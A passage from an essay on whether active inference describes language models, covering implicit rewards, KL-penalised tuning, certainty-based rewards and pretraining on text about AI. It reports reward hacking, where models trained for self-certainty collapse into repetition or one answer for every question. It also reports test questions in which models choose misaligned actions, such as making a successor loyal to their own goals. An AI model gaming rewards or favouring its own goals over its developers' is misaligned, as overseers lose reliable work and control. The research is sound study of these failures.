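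Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a more serious limitation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained language models to favour answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, then tested them on paraphrases of the same answers. The implicit rewards ranked the original pairs perfectly but got only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs right. Guessing would have got half right, so training had pushed the ranking of the paraphrases in the wrong direction. Explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of an answer, ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly. Implicit rewards did as well as explicit ones, or better, when the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics. The experiments, on models with at most 8 billion parameters, suggest that an apparent preference for agreeing can be largely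 a preference for certain words.

Razin and colleagues also trained models to recognise a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. On new graphs, the implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, but the models never produced a valid route. A model can rank an answer highly and almost never give it because the implicit reward is a log-ratio, which measures relative change. Raising an answer's probability from one in a trillion to two in a trillion adds as much implicit reward as raising it from 0.3 to 0.6.

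Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper concludes that any language model's outputs are optimal for some reward. That includes a base model, which nobody has trained on rewards. So being able to describe a model's probabilities as preferences doesn't show that the model has any. The description is more informative for a tuned model, because developers trained it on a reward and can check whether the log-ratios agree with that reward.

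### What the 0.76 is a probability of

The tuned model outputs "no" 76% of the time, so 0.76 is a correct forecast of its own behaviour. Of the base model's answers that would pass the filter, 76% are also "no". Neither fact establishes whether the number also expresses a belief about anything else.

The tuned model's probability of 0.76 for "no" is a poor prediction of what people write. Writers still say "no" 30% of the time, so raising the probability from 0.3 to 0.76 increases the model's average surprise at their answers from 0.61 to 1.08. Tuning has introduced an error by the standard used to train the base model, although 0.3 was too low by the standard of the tuning objective.

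The tuned model's probability of saying "no" also doesn't measure how likely "no" is to be correct. If β were 1, the model would say "no" 54% of the time, and if β were 0.1, about 99.99% of the time, but changing β adds no information about the question. The probability also doesn't depend on why raters rewarded "no". Someone who asks "Is there anything wrong with my business plan?" may reward "no" because it is true or because it is pleasant to hear.

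In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that researchers often confuse three distributions here. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. Writers might mention heads in 80% of their sentences about the coin, and a model of text should match that rate. A speaker trying to guess as many tosses as possible correctly should always say "heads". Only a speaker reporting the odds would say 60%.

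Wagner and Abend treat text as the work of a speaker with beliefs, desires and intentions. The probability that the speaker says "heads" equals the probability of heads if the speaker's belief is correct and the speaker wants to answer in proportion to it. A speaker who wants to be accurate has no reason to answer that way. Many studies have found tuned models overconfident because the probability of their answers exceeds how often the answers are right. Wagner and Abend call this inference a category error, since a good guesser should put nearly all the probability on one answer. They recommend asking the model to state a probability in its answer instead. They concede that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated too, but cite evidence that they are better calibrated than output probabilities.

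Reward pushes the model towards always saying "no", and the penalty pulls it back towards what people write, so the 0.76 lies between the frequency of "no" in text and 1. Korbak and colleagues value the penalty partly because users can measure a model's uncertainty if it keeps a full distribution, and they cite evidence that large models' estimates are well calibrated. But tuning preserves the base model's odds only between answers that earn the same reward, and in the example it multiplied the odds of "no" by more than seven.

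Someone who sees only the 0.76 can't tell how much of it comes from prediction and how much from reward. With β at 0.5, these all produce it:

| Base model's probability of "no" | Extra reward for "no" |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.30 | 1 |

A tuned model may still have beliefs, because a belief could show in many answers instead of in one output probability. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpret it as the model's degree of belief, and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find this description useful for highly capable models. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that even a sound argument against beliefs in models trained only on text need not apply to models after further training. If the tuned model said "no" 76% of the time but put the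 chance of "no" being correct at 95%, and its advice on related questions fitted the 95%, the 95% would be the better candidate for its belief.

### Matching the parts to active inference

Korbak and colleagues mention active inference as a related framework that treats an agent as a generative model and not just as a rule for choosing actions. The parts of the tuning formula correspond roughly to parts of an active-inference agent:

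| Language model | Probability of "no" | Closest part of active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | Predictive distribution, q(o given a plan) |
| exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to one | 0.88 | Preference distribution, C(o) |
| Tuned model | 0.76 | Distribution over plans |

The second row uses the rule that turns utilities into preferences, with rewards divided by β. Multiplying the first two rows and rescaling gives the third.

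The base model fits its place least well. A predictive distribution gives the likely results of a plan, such as finding water after a walk. The base model gives the probability of the answer itself, which is the action. Some active-inference models contain something closer to this, a habit E(plan), which is the probability of each plan before the agent scores it:

```
active inference:  p(plan) ∝ E(plan) × exp(−γ G(plan))
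tuned model:       tuned(y) ∝ base(y) × exp(r(y)/β)
```

The two formulas are identical if the base model is the habit, −r is the score G, and 1/β is γ. For example, if the habit is to say "no" 30% of the time, the scores are −1 for "no" and 0 for "yes", and γ is 2, then the probability of "no" rises to 0.76.

Both comparisons are partly right. The base model learned its 0.3 as a prediction of what other people would write. Tuning then uses the same 0.3 as the default for what the model itself will say.

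An active-inference agent compares its forecasts with C alone, whereas a tuned model's target combines the reward with the base model. A model that only had to match the rescaled reward would output "no" 88% of the time. The tuning objective also has no term for information gain, so the model gets no credit for asking a question that would resolve its uncertainty unless raters reward the question.

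### Preferences over outputs

An active-inference agent has preferences about what it will observe. A thirsty agent, for example, fetches water because it predicts that doing so will lead to the moist mouth it prefers.

The tuning formula assigns the reward to the answer itself. Raters may have preferred "no" because of what it would lead to, but the formula contains only the result of their judgement. It doesn't require the model to forecast how a user will react, so it leaves out the belief about means and ends that the Humean theory requires for action. A large network might still learn to make such forecasts to earn more reward, but researchers would have to study the network to find out.

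Even when the reward depends on a result in the world, such as whether a program passes its tests, training adjusts the probability of the answer, not a separate preference for passing tests. A model does observe its own output, since each token becomes part of the input for the next. So in a limited sense it prefers to observe certain text, but only text that it writes itself.

### The missing loop

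A thirsty agent registers an error if its mouth is still dry after it drinks, whereas a language model usually receives no feedback on the effects of its answers. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents with bodies from "offline" AI systems by the closed loop between action and perception.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argued early on, in *Predictive Minds* (2023), that the difference is one of degree. They regard training as a language model's perception and its outputs as its actions. These outputs change the world when people publish the text on web pages or carry out the plans, when other software takes them as input, and when users come to think differently. Some of these effects then appear in the text that later models learn from, which completes a feedback loop. The loop is slow because, by their estimate, a new generation of a model appeared only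 about once a year.

They describe three ways in which the loop could tighten. A new model could train on published text from earlier models, developers could fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or a model could update continuously as it worked. They expect a model in a tight loop to learn more about itself. They compare this to a person who sees only the feeds of dozens of security cameras and can quickly work out which figure is their own by waving a hand. They also predict that such models would learn to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them act like agents.

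Kulveit and colleagues derive this last prediction from the theory and don't report an experiment that tests it. Ordinary training on text adjusts a model to fit each passage, regardless of whether the model's earlier outputs helped bring that passage about. A model would learn to make the world more predictable only if something strengthened the outputs that had this effect. Reinforcement learning does strengthen outputs because of their effects, but it strengthens those that earn reward, whether or not they make anything more predictable. The prediction therefore applies most naturally to a model that keeps learning by prediction alone.

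Tools close part of the loop within a single task. When a model searches the web or runs a program, the result enters its input and changes the probabilities of its later tokens. Kulveit and colleagues count real-time web search as a minimal version of the loop. If a program fails, the model can try something else, much as a person corrects a reaching movement. But its parameters normally stay the same, and the tuning objective scores the outcome rather than how well the model predicted the tool's output.

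Tools also complicate the formula for the optimum. Adding a token to a text always has the same result, but a search may or may not find the page. Conditioning a whole sequence of events on success would make lucky search results more probable as well as good queries, even though the model can change only its own choices. The simplest version of control as inference has this fault.

### Separate parts or a single distribution

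The 2026 paper *Active Inference*, co-written by Friston, proposes using the framework to characterise agency in AI systems, including those that don't use it. The idea comes from psychiatry, where researchers fit a model to a patient's behaviour and look for the parameters that explain it. An observer who can inspect an agent's beliefs, its preferences and the score it gives each plan can trace why it acted.

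The paper's example is a simulated maze with cheese on one side and a shock on the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Going left or right traps it there. The paper measures "empowerment", the greatest amount of information the agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation. At the start, left and right offer the same odds and so count as one option, which gives the agent two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit. After the cue it has three, or 1.585 bits. In the trap every action leads to the same observation, so it has one, or 0 bits. The paper classes these as intermediate, high and low agency. It concludes that physical restrictions are enough to control agents with no empowerment, but that controlling highly empowered ones requires influencing their preferences.

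The simulation compares positions in one small maze and doesn't involve a language model. Empowerment as defined here also ignores the agent's preferences. The paper notes that if the measure included them, an agent that likes cheese would score zero, because it would always visit the cue first. So the measure can't show how much of the 0.76 reflects a preference. The other part of the proposal is to trace actions to beliefs and preferences, which requires a separate quantity for each. In a tuned model, a researcher would have to infer both from behaviour, and different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same behaviour.

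A researcher who also has the reference model can use the log-ratio to separate predictions from preferences, within the limits that Razin and colleagues found. Another option is to keep them separate from the start. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contrasts tuning, which builds preferences into the model that generates the answers, with a pipeline that leaves the base model fixed and selects among its answers. The filter that kept 395 of 1,000 answers takes the second approach. It outputs "no" 76% of the time, as the tuned model does, but the base model's probability of 0.3 for "no" is still available as a prediction, and a developer can change the filter without changing that probability.

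## Which objections and replies carry over to language models

Critics objected to active inference as an account of people and animals, which perceive, predict and act at once. During pretraining, which produces the base model, a language model only predicts. Tuning then uses a reward to change the probabilities with which the model produces text. An objection can therefore hold for the base model but fail for the tuned model, or the reverse.

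### Rewarding a model for its own certainty

The dark-room problem doesn't arise in pretraining, because it requires an agent whose actions affect what it observes. The model lowers its surprise at the text it is given, but it can't choose text that is very easy to predict, such as a page that repeats a single word.

It can arise when developers reward a model for being certain of its own output. Each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, so it can lower its surprise by writing predictable text. Researchers have tried such rewards because correct answers are expensive to collect and models are often more confident when they are right. One version rewards each answer with the log probability the model gives it, which is the answer's surprise with the sign reversed.

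Suppose the base model again says "no" 30% of the time and "yes" 70% of the time, and the penalty for moving away from it is again β = 0.5. If the log probability replaces the raters' reward, the objective becomes:

```
E_tuned[ln tuned(y)] − β KL[tuned ‖ base]
  = (1 − β) E_tuned[ln tuned(y)] + β E_tuned[ln base(y)]

unchanged model:  −0.61
always "no":      −0.60
always "yes":     −0.18
```

When β is below 1, always saying "yes" maximises both terms, so the penalty preserves no variety in the model's answers. With the raters' reward, the same penalty left the model saying "no" 76% of the time.

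In practice these rewards often help at first. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 35,000 maths prompts without answers. Rewarding only low entropy at each token raised its average score on five maths benchmarks from 24.9% to 42.9%. Two standard methods that rewarded correct answers reached 42.1% and 43.9%.

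In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language model for "self-certainty", which measures how far its next-token predictions are from giving every token the same probability. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,500 maths problems. Its score on one maths test rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, while rewarding correct answers instead raised the score to 63.6%. Its score on a programming test rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the model rewarded for correct maths answers scored 8.5%.

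Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain all such gains. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial improvements after about ten training steps on a single unlabelled example, in a model pretrained from scratch on data screened for contamination.

But better reasoning may not explain them either. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined a model's answers to about 500 maths problems. After 20 training steps, the number of correct answers in the required format had risen from 260 to 288, but the number correct in any format had slipped from 291 to 289. The model had mostly learned to format its answers properly. By step 40, the number of correct answers had fallen. The paper gives the total as 235, but its breakdown by format adds up to 261.

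Zhang and colleagues also found little benefit for models already tuned to follow instructions. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports strong gains for such models, so the question remains unsettled. Agarwal and colleagues found smaller gains with a Llama model than with Qwen models, and almost none on a task that required predicting one person's values. They also used results on a validation set to decide when to stop training early.

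Longer training shows why stopping early matters. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards based on certainty or on agreement among a model's own answers. Performance rose and then fell with all five. Nearly every setting they tried eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The failures took different forms:

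- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each additional token lowers the total probability.
- Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.
- Rewarding self-certainty or agreement with the majority answer led to a slower decline.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes an outcome even closer to the dark room. The researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. After training collapsed, the model wrote an almost random string of tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the tokens before it didn't have to be predictable.

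These papers describe the failures as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The comparison with the dark room is an inference, but it is more than a metaphor because the model lowers its surprise by controlling what it will observe. The main difference is that becoming more certain also improves the model's answers for a while, as long as its most confident answers tend to be right. He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and in 22 cases training strengthened its initial preference, whether right or wrong.

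### Why a model gives every problem the same answer

Strengthening each initial preference doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to different problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation, starting from He and colleagues' finding that training on at most 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking.

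Some of a model's parameters affect its answer to one problem, while others push all its answers in the same direction, for example towards a particular number. With N problems, the parameters specific to each problem receive 1/N of the training signal, but the shared parameters receive a signal from all of them. Adding more problems makes each answer take longer to settle, so a small shared bias has more time to grow.

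Ding works this out for problems with two possible answers, where the model samples three answers and rewards those that agree with the majority. Let p be the initial probability of the favoured answer to each problem, and λ the strength of the shared parameter's effect. Different problems favour different answers at the start. Ding's formula, with a constant of about 2.6 measured in simulations, gives the number of problems at which collapse begins:

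```
F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)
critical number ≈ 2.6 / (λ² × ln(0.096 / F(p)))
```

If λ is 0.1 and the model starts with 60% confidence in each answer, the critical number is about 370. At 70% confidence, it is about 1,900. Above roughly 79%, a small shared bias shrinks instead of growing, so the simplified model doesn't collapse however many problems there are.

Ding also tested the explanation in a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. But the theory's predictions for individual runs were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. Researchers still need to test the theory on large language models. The other certainty experiments also used mostly small models, many with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the timing of a collapse may differ in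 the largest systems.

### Replies to the dark room

Friston's original reply was that surprise depends on the agent's model, and a person's model makes a dark room surprising. This suggests a remedy for certainty rewards: measure certainty with a separate model that stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues tried this by scoring answers with a frozen copy of the base model. Around the 100th update, the model in training began ending its answers with an extra problem that it had already solved. The frozen model gave this text a high certainty score, but the answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed.

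A fixed model therefore helps only if it assigns low probability to the easy escapes, and this one assigned high probability to solved exercises. When Zhao and colleagues let the scoring model change along with the model in training, this failure didn't occur. This conflicts with the example of the locked-in agent, which stayed in its room because its expectations adapted. But their result covers a limited period of training, and He and colleagues later found that self-certainty rewards also led to a decline.

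*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports more stable training when the reward draws on a second view of the data and doesn't depend directly on the model's current state. The frozen scorer didn't depend on the model's current state either, so this independence isn't enough. A better test is whether the model can raise its reward without getting more answers right.

Rewards from outside the model can pass this test. He and colleagues point to compilers and proof checkers, whose results don't depend on how confident the model is. They found sustained improvement when the reward came from checking solutions to problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify, though they describe this evidence as preliminary. An external reward works like the fixed preferences that led the thirsty agent out of the dark room. A model can still exploit a badly designed reward or a faulty test, but it can't earn the reward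 through certainty alone.

The exploration reply doesn't carry over to a model rewarded only for certainty, because the reward penalises uncertain text as the model writes it and doesn't take into account what the text might reveal. Zhang and colleagues found that words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning, became less frequent during training. In one model their frequency fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps.

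Defenders can also add expectations, for example by suggesting that people expect company or hikes. Ding tried something comparable by rewarding the small network for giving varied answers across problems. This stopped the simplest collapse, but the instability moved to another shared direction and accuracy still fell. Sun and Firestone's complaint about adding expectations one at a time seems to apply here, although Ding doesn't discuss their argument.

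The dark-room objection therefore applies to language models only when they are rewarded solely for certainty or agreement with themselves. It doesn't apply to pretraining, or to models whose reward depends on something they can't satisfy by becoming more certain.

### Expecting AI systems to misbehave

Sun and Firestone argued that if predictions drove action, someone who expected to drink too much would drink more. They considered this absurd as an account of people, but it may be roughly true of a base model. If a prompt describes the model as an AI assistant, its output is its prediction of what an AI assistant would write, so a model that predicts that AI systems will misbehave should misbehave too.

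In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from similar text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, including research papers, news articles and science fiction, that showed AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

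They then asked 4,174 questions that offered a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, so these tested whether the effects generalised. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

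| Training text | Questions with related documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The optimistic documents had a much larger effect than the pessimistic ones. Adding the pessimistic documents raised misaligned choices by only six points, and had no effect on questions without related documents. The filtering result is better evidence that ordinary text about AI makes models behave worse. But the filtered model also learned less about the situations in the questions, so it may have chosen the misaligned option less often because it hadn't learned what made that option attractive.

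Tice and colleagues say the questions measure how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave. For a base model, this prediction and the model's own choice are the same number. The result is therefore a clear case of a prediction producing what it predicts, but the experiment can't show that one state causes another. The artificial documents also gave reasons for the AI's choices, so the models may have learned a pattern of reasoning as well as an expectation. Asking each model separately what AI systems usually do and what it would do itself would help distinguish the two.

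The effects partly persisted after further training. Tice and colleagues tuned all four models in the same way, first on example conversations and then with DPO. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The formula for the optimum of tuning suggests that a difference might persist because tuning multiplies the starting odds of each answer rather than replacing them. If it multiplied the odds of the aligned answer over the misaligned one by five, a starting rate of 45% misaligned choices would fall to 14%, and a starting rate of 9% would fall to 2%. The experiment didn't follow this pattern closely. The model that started at 9% became slightly worse in some tests, which Tice and colleagues attribute to tuning examples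 that mostly covered toxicity and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking.

The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also complicates the simple account, because after tuning it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about undesirable behaviour early may make it easier to train away. However, adding similar documents late in pretraining produced a lasting increase in misaligned choices. A pessimistic expectation can therefore influence a model's behaviour, but later training can change its effect.

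The person who expects to drink too much and leaves their cash at home uses a pessimistic forecast to pursue a different outcome from the one they predict. Tuning could make something similar possible in a language model by rewarding it for avoiding behaviour it recognises as bad. But in this experiment the developers supplied the goal, and there is no evidence that the models used their forecasts to plan.

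In active inference, only proprioceptive predictions engage reflexes directly, and language models have a similar restriction. A next-token prediction becomes an action when the system samples that token, but a prediction that the market will crash produces only a sentence about the crash. The objection therefore accurately describes how a base model generates a character's words, though the model's forecasts about the rest of the world need not affect anything.

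These results come from small models answering two-option questions. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining from different random starting points, and they didn't use reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which is now common. Their study shows that expectations about AI can influence a model's choices, but not how large the effect would be in an agent that carries out long tasks.

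### Precision and sampling temperature

Active inference uses precision to explain when an agent revises a prediction and when it acts to make the prediction true. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while it is in use, so it can't revise them in response to an error, but it can still revise its output because the prompt affects the probabilities of the next token. This leaves open what, if anything, in the model determines whether it responds to an error by revising the prediction or by acting to make it true.

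Sampling temperature, a setting that makes output more or less random, looks like a candidate. The system divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. If a model outputs "no" 76% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will do so 91% of the time at 0.5 and 64% of the time at 2. Agarwal and colleagues point out that changing the temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability.

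Temperature also doesn't change how much weight the model gives to new evidence compared with what it already expected. Suppose that a model's training favours "no" by 4 to 1, but a document in the prompt favours "yes" by 2 to 1. If the model combines them by Bayes' rule, it favours "no" by 2 to 1. Halving the temperature squares those odds, while giving the document three times the weight changes only its own contribution:

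```
temperature of 0.5:         (4 × 1/2)²  = 4      "no" 80% of the time
document weighted by 3:     4 × (1/2)³  = 1/2    "no" 33% of the time
```

Only the second change has the same effect as precision in perception. Temperature is closer to γ, which determines how strictly an active-inference agent follows its scores for plans. γ does not determine whether the agent drinks or concludes that it is dehydrated.

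Agarwal and colleagues also tried a more flexible way to increase certainty without changing the model's parameters. At each token, they adjusted the scores directly until the entropy was low enough. The most probable token stayed the same, but the order of the others could change. On difficult scientific programming problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 10.7% with this method, 7.6% with an adaptive temperature and 4.6% with neither. The method can therefore change the model's answers, but it still doesn't distinguish evidence in the prompt from expectations learned in training.

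The penalty β balances the base model's predictions against reward only during training. Afterward, nobody can use β to make the model act in one conversation and revise its view in another.

A better candidate might be attention, the mechanism inside a language model that controls how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Attention could give more weight to reliable evidence. To be a full counterpart to precision, though, these weights would also have to affect whether the model acts. Suppose a program the model wrote fails a test. The model could conclude that its approach doesn't work, or keep editing the program until it passes. If researchers could switch the model from one response to the other by changing how much weight it gave to the failed test, they would have evidence for such a counterpart.

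Without such evidence, the claim that precision turns a belief into a goal doesn't carry over. A tuned model can keep the same tendency across many conversations because its parameters don't change, rather than because it has assigned the tendency high precision.

Fixed parameters make Klein's objection about contaminated water less serious. A single state no longer has to both resist evidence and respond to it, because the parameters stay the same while the output responds to a warning in the prompt. But fixed parameters don't guarantee a sensible response, which still depends on training.

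### Looking for a separate store of preferences

The most successful reply in defense of active inference gave the agent a separate preference distribution. A tuned language model outputs only one distribution. Many combinations of prediction and reward could produce its 0.76 for "no", so the reply fails if we have only the tuned output.

Keeping the base model helps a developer recover what tuning added. It doesn't necessarily help the tuned model, which can run without the base model's probabilities. In that case, the developer has both distributions but the tuned model uses only its own, whereas the agent that preferred red in a blue world used both of its distributions each time it chose.

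Even with the base model, the recovered reward may not be independent of prediction. He and colleagues apply the formula for the optimum to a model that receives a reward of 1 for agreeing with its own majority answer. With β = 0.5 and a base model that says "yes" 70% of the time, the optimal model says "yes" 94.5% of the time. If the developers repeat the process from each new optimum, the next two figures are 99.2% and 99.9%. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that it approaches the same result if the majority answer never changes and each step makes it more probable.

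After the first round, comparing the tuned model with the base model correctly reveals a reward of 1 for "yes". But the model received this reward only because it was already likely to say "yes". The spaghetti diner acquired his taste in the same way, by counting what he happened to order. Comparing the two models usefully separates preferences from predictions only if the reward came from something other than the model's own predictions.

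Alternatively, the tuned model may still have a separate internal state for how likely an answer is to be true. Zhao and colleagues compared self-certainty on right and wrong answers after training. Models tuned on self-certainty were more certain of both, but the gap between them was clearer than in models tuned on correct answers. Tuning therefore left information about correctness in the model's probabilities.

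This is weak evidence for a separate belief. Self-certainty is calculated from the output distribution, and it was also the quantity that training rewarded. He et al. found that as majority-vote training continued, the model's reward for agreeing with itself kept rising while its accuracy fell. Smolin and Wilder's method of inferring one degree of belief from several outputs is more promising. It could distinguish a belief about a question from a habit of saying "no", though it doesn't by itself locate the belief inside the network.

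A stronger test would adapt the example of the two agents that agreed about the colours they would see but preferred different ones. Researchers could tune two copies of a base model with opposite rewards for saying "no" and give both the same information about the question. If an internal state stayed the same in both copies and still predicted their advice and bets on related questions, it would be a good candidate for a belief. A state that changed with the reward and affected which answer they gave would be a better candidate for a preference.

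In roughly the opposite test, Tice and colleagues kept tuning the same and changed what the models had read about AI, and the models' choices changed. A Humean could say that the documents changed the models' beliefs about which action was best. But the documents also showed AI systems making those choices, so they may have given the models new tendencies that work like preferences. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so we can't assume that training on text affects only beliefs.

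A language model could store preferences separately from beliefs, but we can't tell from its tuned probabilities whether it does. The two are most clearly separate when a filter selects among the answers of an unchanged base model, as long as the filter's standard doesn't come from the base model's own confidence.

### Redescribing a language model

The last reply was that active inference is a way of describing systems, so it can't be refuted by showing that their parts work differently. This carries over very easily to language models, because for any output distribution one can score each answer by its surprise and describe the model as favouring answers with low scores. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues proved, in reinforcement learning terms, that any language model is optimal for some reward.

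Kulveit and colleagues go further than this, because researchers can test their claim by tightening the loop between a model's actions and its perceptions and observing what happens. No comparable test exists for a description that fits every possible model.

One can describe the model that gives every question the same final answer as strongly preferring that answer and acting successfully on that preference. The same method can describe the model before its collapse, when it solved maths problems well, by assigning it different preferences. Each description fits everything the model did at that stage, but neither would have let a researcher predict the collapse.

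Ding's explanation makes testable claims, including that removing a shared direction will prevent collapse, as it did in the small network. That result supports a mechanism whether researchers call the model's favourite answer a prediction, a preference or neither. Researchers can therefore apply the redescription to language models, but doing so gives no reason to think that the models' beliefs and desires are the same, or that they have any.
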